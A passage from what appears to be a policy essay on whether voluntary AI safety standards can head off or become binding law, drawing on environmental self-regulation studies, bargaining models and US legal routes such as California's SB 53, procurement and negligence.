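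Maxwell and colleagues also studied American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required it. They measured how likely each state was to regulate by its membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. States with more members per person had lower releases for each dollar of goods shipped, after allowing for income, population and other differences. Membership is an imperfect measure, since people who care about pollution may also put pressure on firms as customers or employees. But the result fits the theory. It is also compatible with King and Lenox's finding that the chemical industry's voluntary code didn't make its members improve faster, because firms may have been responding to the threat of a law rather than to the code.

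The bargaining effect can fail for several reasons:

- **The law is too unlikely.** If the public finds it too hard to organise, firms have no reason to do anything voluntarily.
- **The law is almost certain.** If it is very easy for the public to organise, averting a law may cost firms more than it saves. They may do nothing voluntarily and lobby over the law instead.
- **Companies leave the work to each other.** Each would like its rivals to pay for the restraint that keeps the law away. Maxwell and colleagues think firms should be allowed to coordinate for this reason, but in AI that raises the antitrust problem.
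- **The company wants the law.** Microsoft and OpenAI have both asked for mandatory rules. A mandate that costs rivals more than it costs the company isn't much of a threat.
- **Good behaviour doesn't change the odds.** If Congress will pass or reject a bill whatever companies do, a voluntary standard can't avert it.

The model also assumes that firms can't reverse their voluntary measures, for example because they have built cleaner equipment into their factories. But an AI company can rewrite a safety policy quickly, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when the political climate changed. A standard that companies accepted under a 50 per cent threat might not last if the threat fell to 10 per cent.

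Maxwell and colleagues still give a good argument for accepting a modest voluntary standard. Under some conditions, it leaves the public better off than a somewhat stricter law that people would have to campaign for. But their model assumes that people can see how much pollution each firm has cut, whereas outsiders can't see how well an AI company's safeguards work. The public might therefore stop campaigning for a law in return for safeguards that do very little.

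That risk seems real. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. When companies adopted modest environmental programmes, all three groups became less likely to seek much stricter laws. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Environmental programmes aren't AI standards, but the result suggests that the full industry consensus a government might be waiting for could reduce demand for a law the most.

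The order of moves can also matter. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a company that acts on its own before a regulator tries to negotiate an agreement, with legislation as the fallback. In the model, the company's early action leaves the regulator with less to gain from a law, so the regulator puts less effort into getting one passed, which weakens the threat of legislation in the negotiation.

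In a hypothetical example, a company adopts measures that cost it 20 before talks with the regulator, and the chance of a law that would cost it 100 falls from 50 to 30 per cent. If the talks fail, the company expects to pay 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. It will therefore accept an agreement that costs up to 44 in total, compared with 50 if it had not acted early. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, such early action leaves society worse off when the regulator then negotiates, but better off when the regulator can only legislate. They note that an earlier model with a different order of moves and subsidies for firms reached the opposite conclusion, so the result may not hold generally.

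President Trump's promise not to limit AI development made a federal mandate look less likely. Companies still faced some threat from bills in Congress, the states and the European Union, which may help explain why they agreed to anything.

A government can wait without giving up its leverage if it sets a deadline and says what it will do then. For example, it could promise to adopt the companies' text if that text includes independent testing, and to write its own rule otherwise.

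### How a voluntary standard becomes an obligation

Voluntary standards can gain legal force even if no law restates them. In the United States, this can already happen in several ways, though most apply only to some companies or only after something has gone wrong.

| Route | What gives the standard force | Open for frontier AI in the US in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | A law or regulation refers to the standard and requires companies to follow it | Mostly closed, because no federal agency has general power to set safety rules for frontier models |
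| California's SB 53 | A company writes the standard into its published safety framework, which it must follow | Yes, for the largest developers |
| Government purchasing | An agency makes the standard a condition of its contract | Yes, for companies that sell to the government |
| Private contracts | A customer requires the supplier to comply | Yes, but few customers have enough bargaining power |
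| Insurance | An insurer refuses cover or charges more without compliance | In principle, though insurers have few past AI disasters from which to set prices |
| Negligence | A court treats the standard as evidence of what a careful company would do | Yes, usually after someone has been harmed |

On the EA Forum, a discussion site, O'Keefe and colleagues describe a path for safety standards that usually ends in incorporation by reference. They worry that legislators will overlook good safety practices if nobody has turned them into a standard by the time a law is written. They think building an organisation that could write such standards for advanced AI would take several years, so starting only after researchers had solved the technical problems would be a mistake. This is a good reason to begin drafting early, whether companies or officials take the lead.

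A commenter on their post, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, pointed out that standards are most useful for spreading good practice from the leading companies to everyone else, and are hard to use to influence the leaders. The frontier developers are those leaders, so a standard that only described their current practice would change little at the companies where the danger is greatest.

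Incorporated standards are also slow to update. A federal regulation normally incorporates one edition of a standard, and the agency has to amend the regulation before a newer edition becomes binding. That works well for ladders and fire doors but badly for a hacking test that might need to change every few months. The European Union's approved standards are more flexible because a company can show that it complies with the AI Act in another way, as it can with the Code of Practice.

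The bills in Congress would create the missing federal regulator. Until one passes, California probably offers the quickest way to make voluntary standards binding. SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice into their frameworks. If a company wrote SAFA's testing method into its framework, breaking that commitment would violate state law, even though SAFA itself could not punish anyone. The same would apply to the internal controls that the six companies promised the White House by the end of January if a company put them in its published framework, but it could choose to leave them out.

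The president can also set conditions on federal purchasing without Congress. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. An administration could use contracts in the same way to require independent safety tests. But a developer could refuse to sell to the government, and contract terms might cover only the version the government buys.

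Private customers are in a weaker position. In some industries, one large buyer can make all its suppliers adopt a standard because they need its business. Roberts and Ziosi point out that companies in every sector use the same AI models, which means few customers matter enough to their suppliers to make such demands. Their interviewees, like Nguyen and colleagues, thought it might make more sense to certify organisations than models, which keep changing. Some companies have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI.

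The Federal Trade Commission could also give standards some force. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the agency had repeatedly implied that following best practices and independent standards might help a company show that it complied with laws the agency enforces, or might even be required. These hints are much weaker than a rule, and a new chair can drop them.

Negligence law might discourage companies from agreeing on a standard that is too lenient. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The owners could argue that most tugs on that coast didn't carry radios, but a federal appeals court held them liable in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting new safety devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. AI companies that all followed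 the same weak standard could still be held liable.

The threat of lawsuits can also make a standard vaguer, because a plaintiff could use a precise promise against a company that broke it. But a court doesn't have to wait for an industry to agree. In the tug case, only one company on the coast routinely supplied its tugs with radios, and its example helped show that the others could have done the same.
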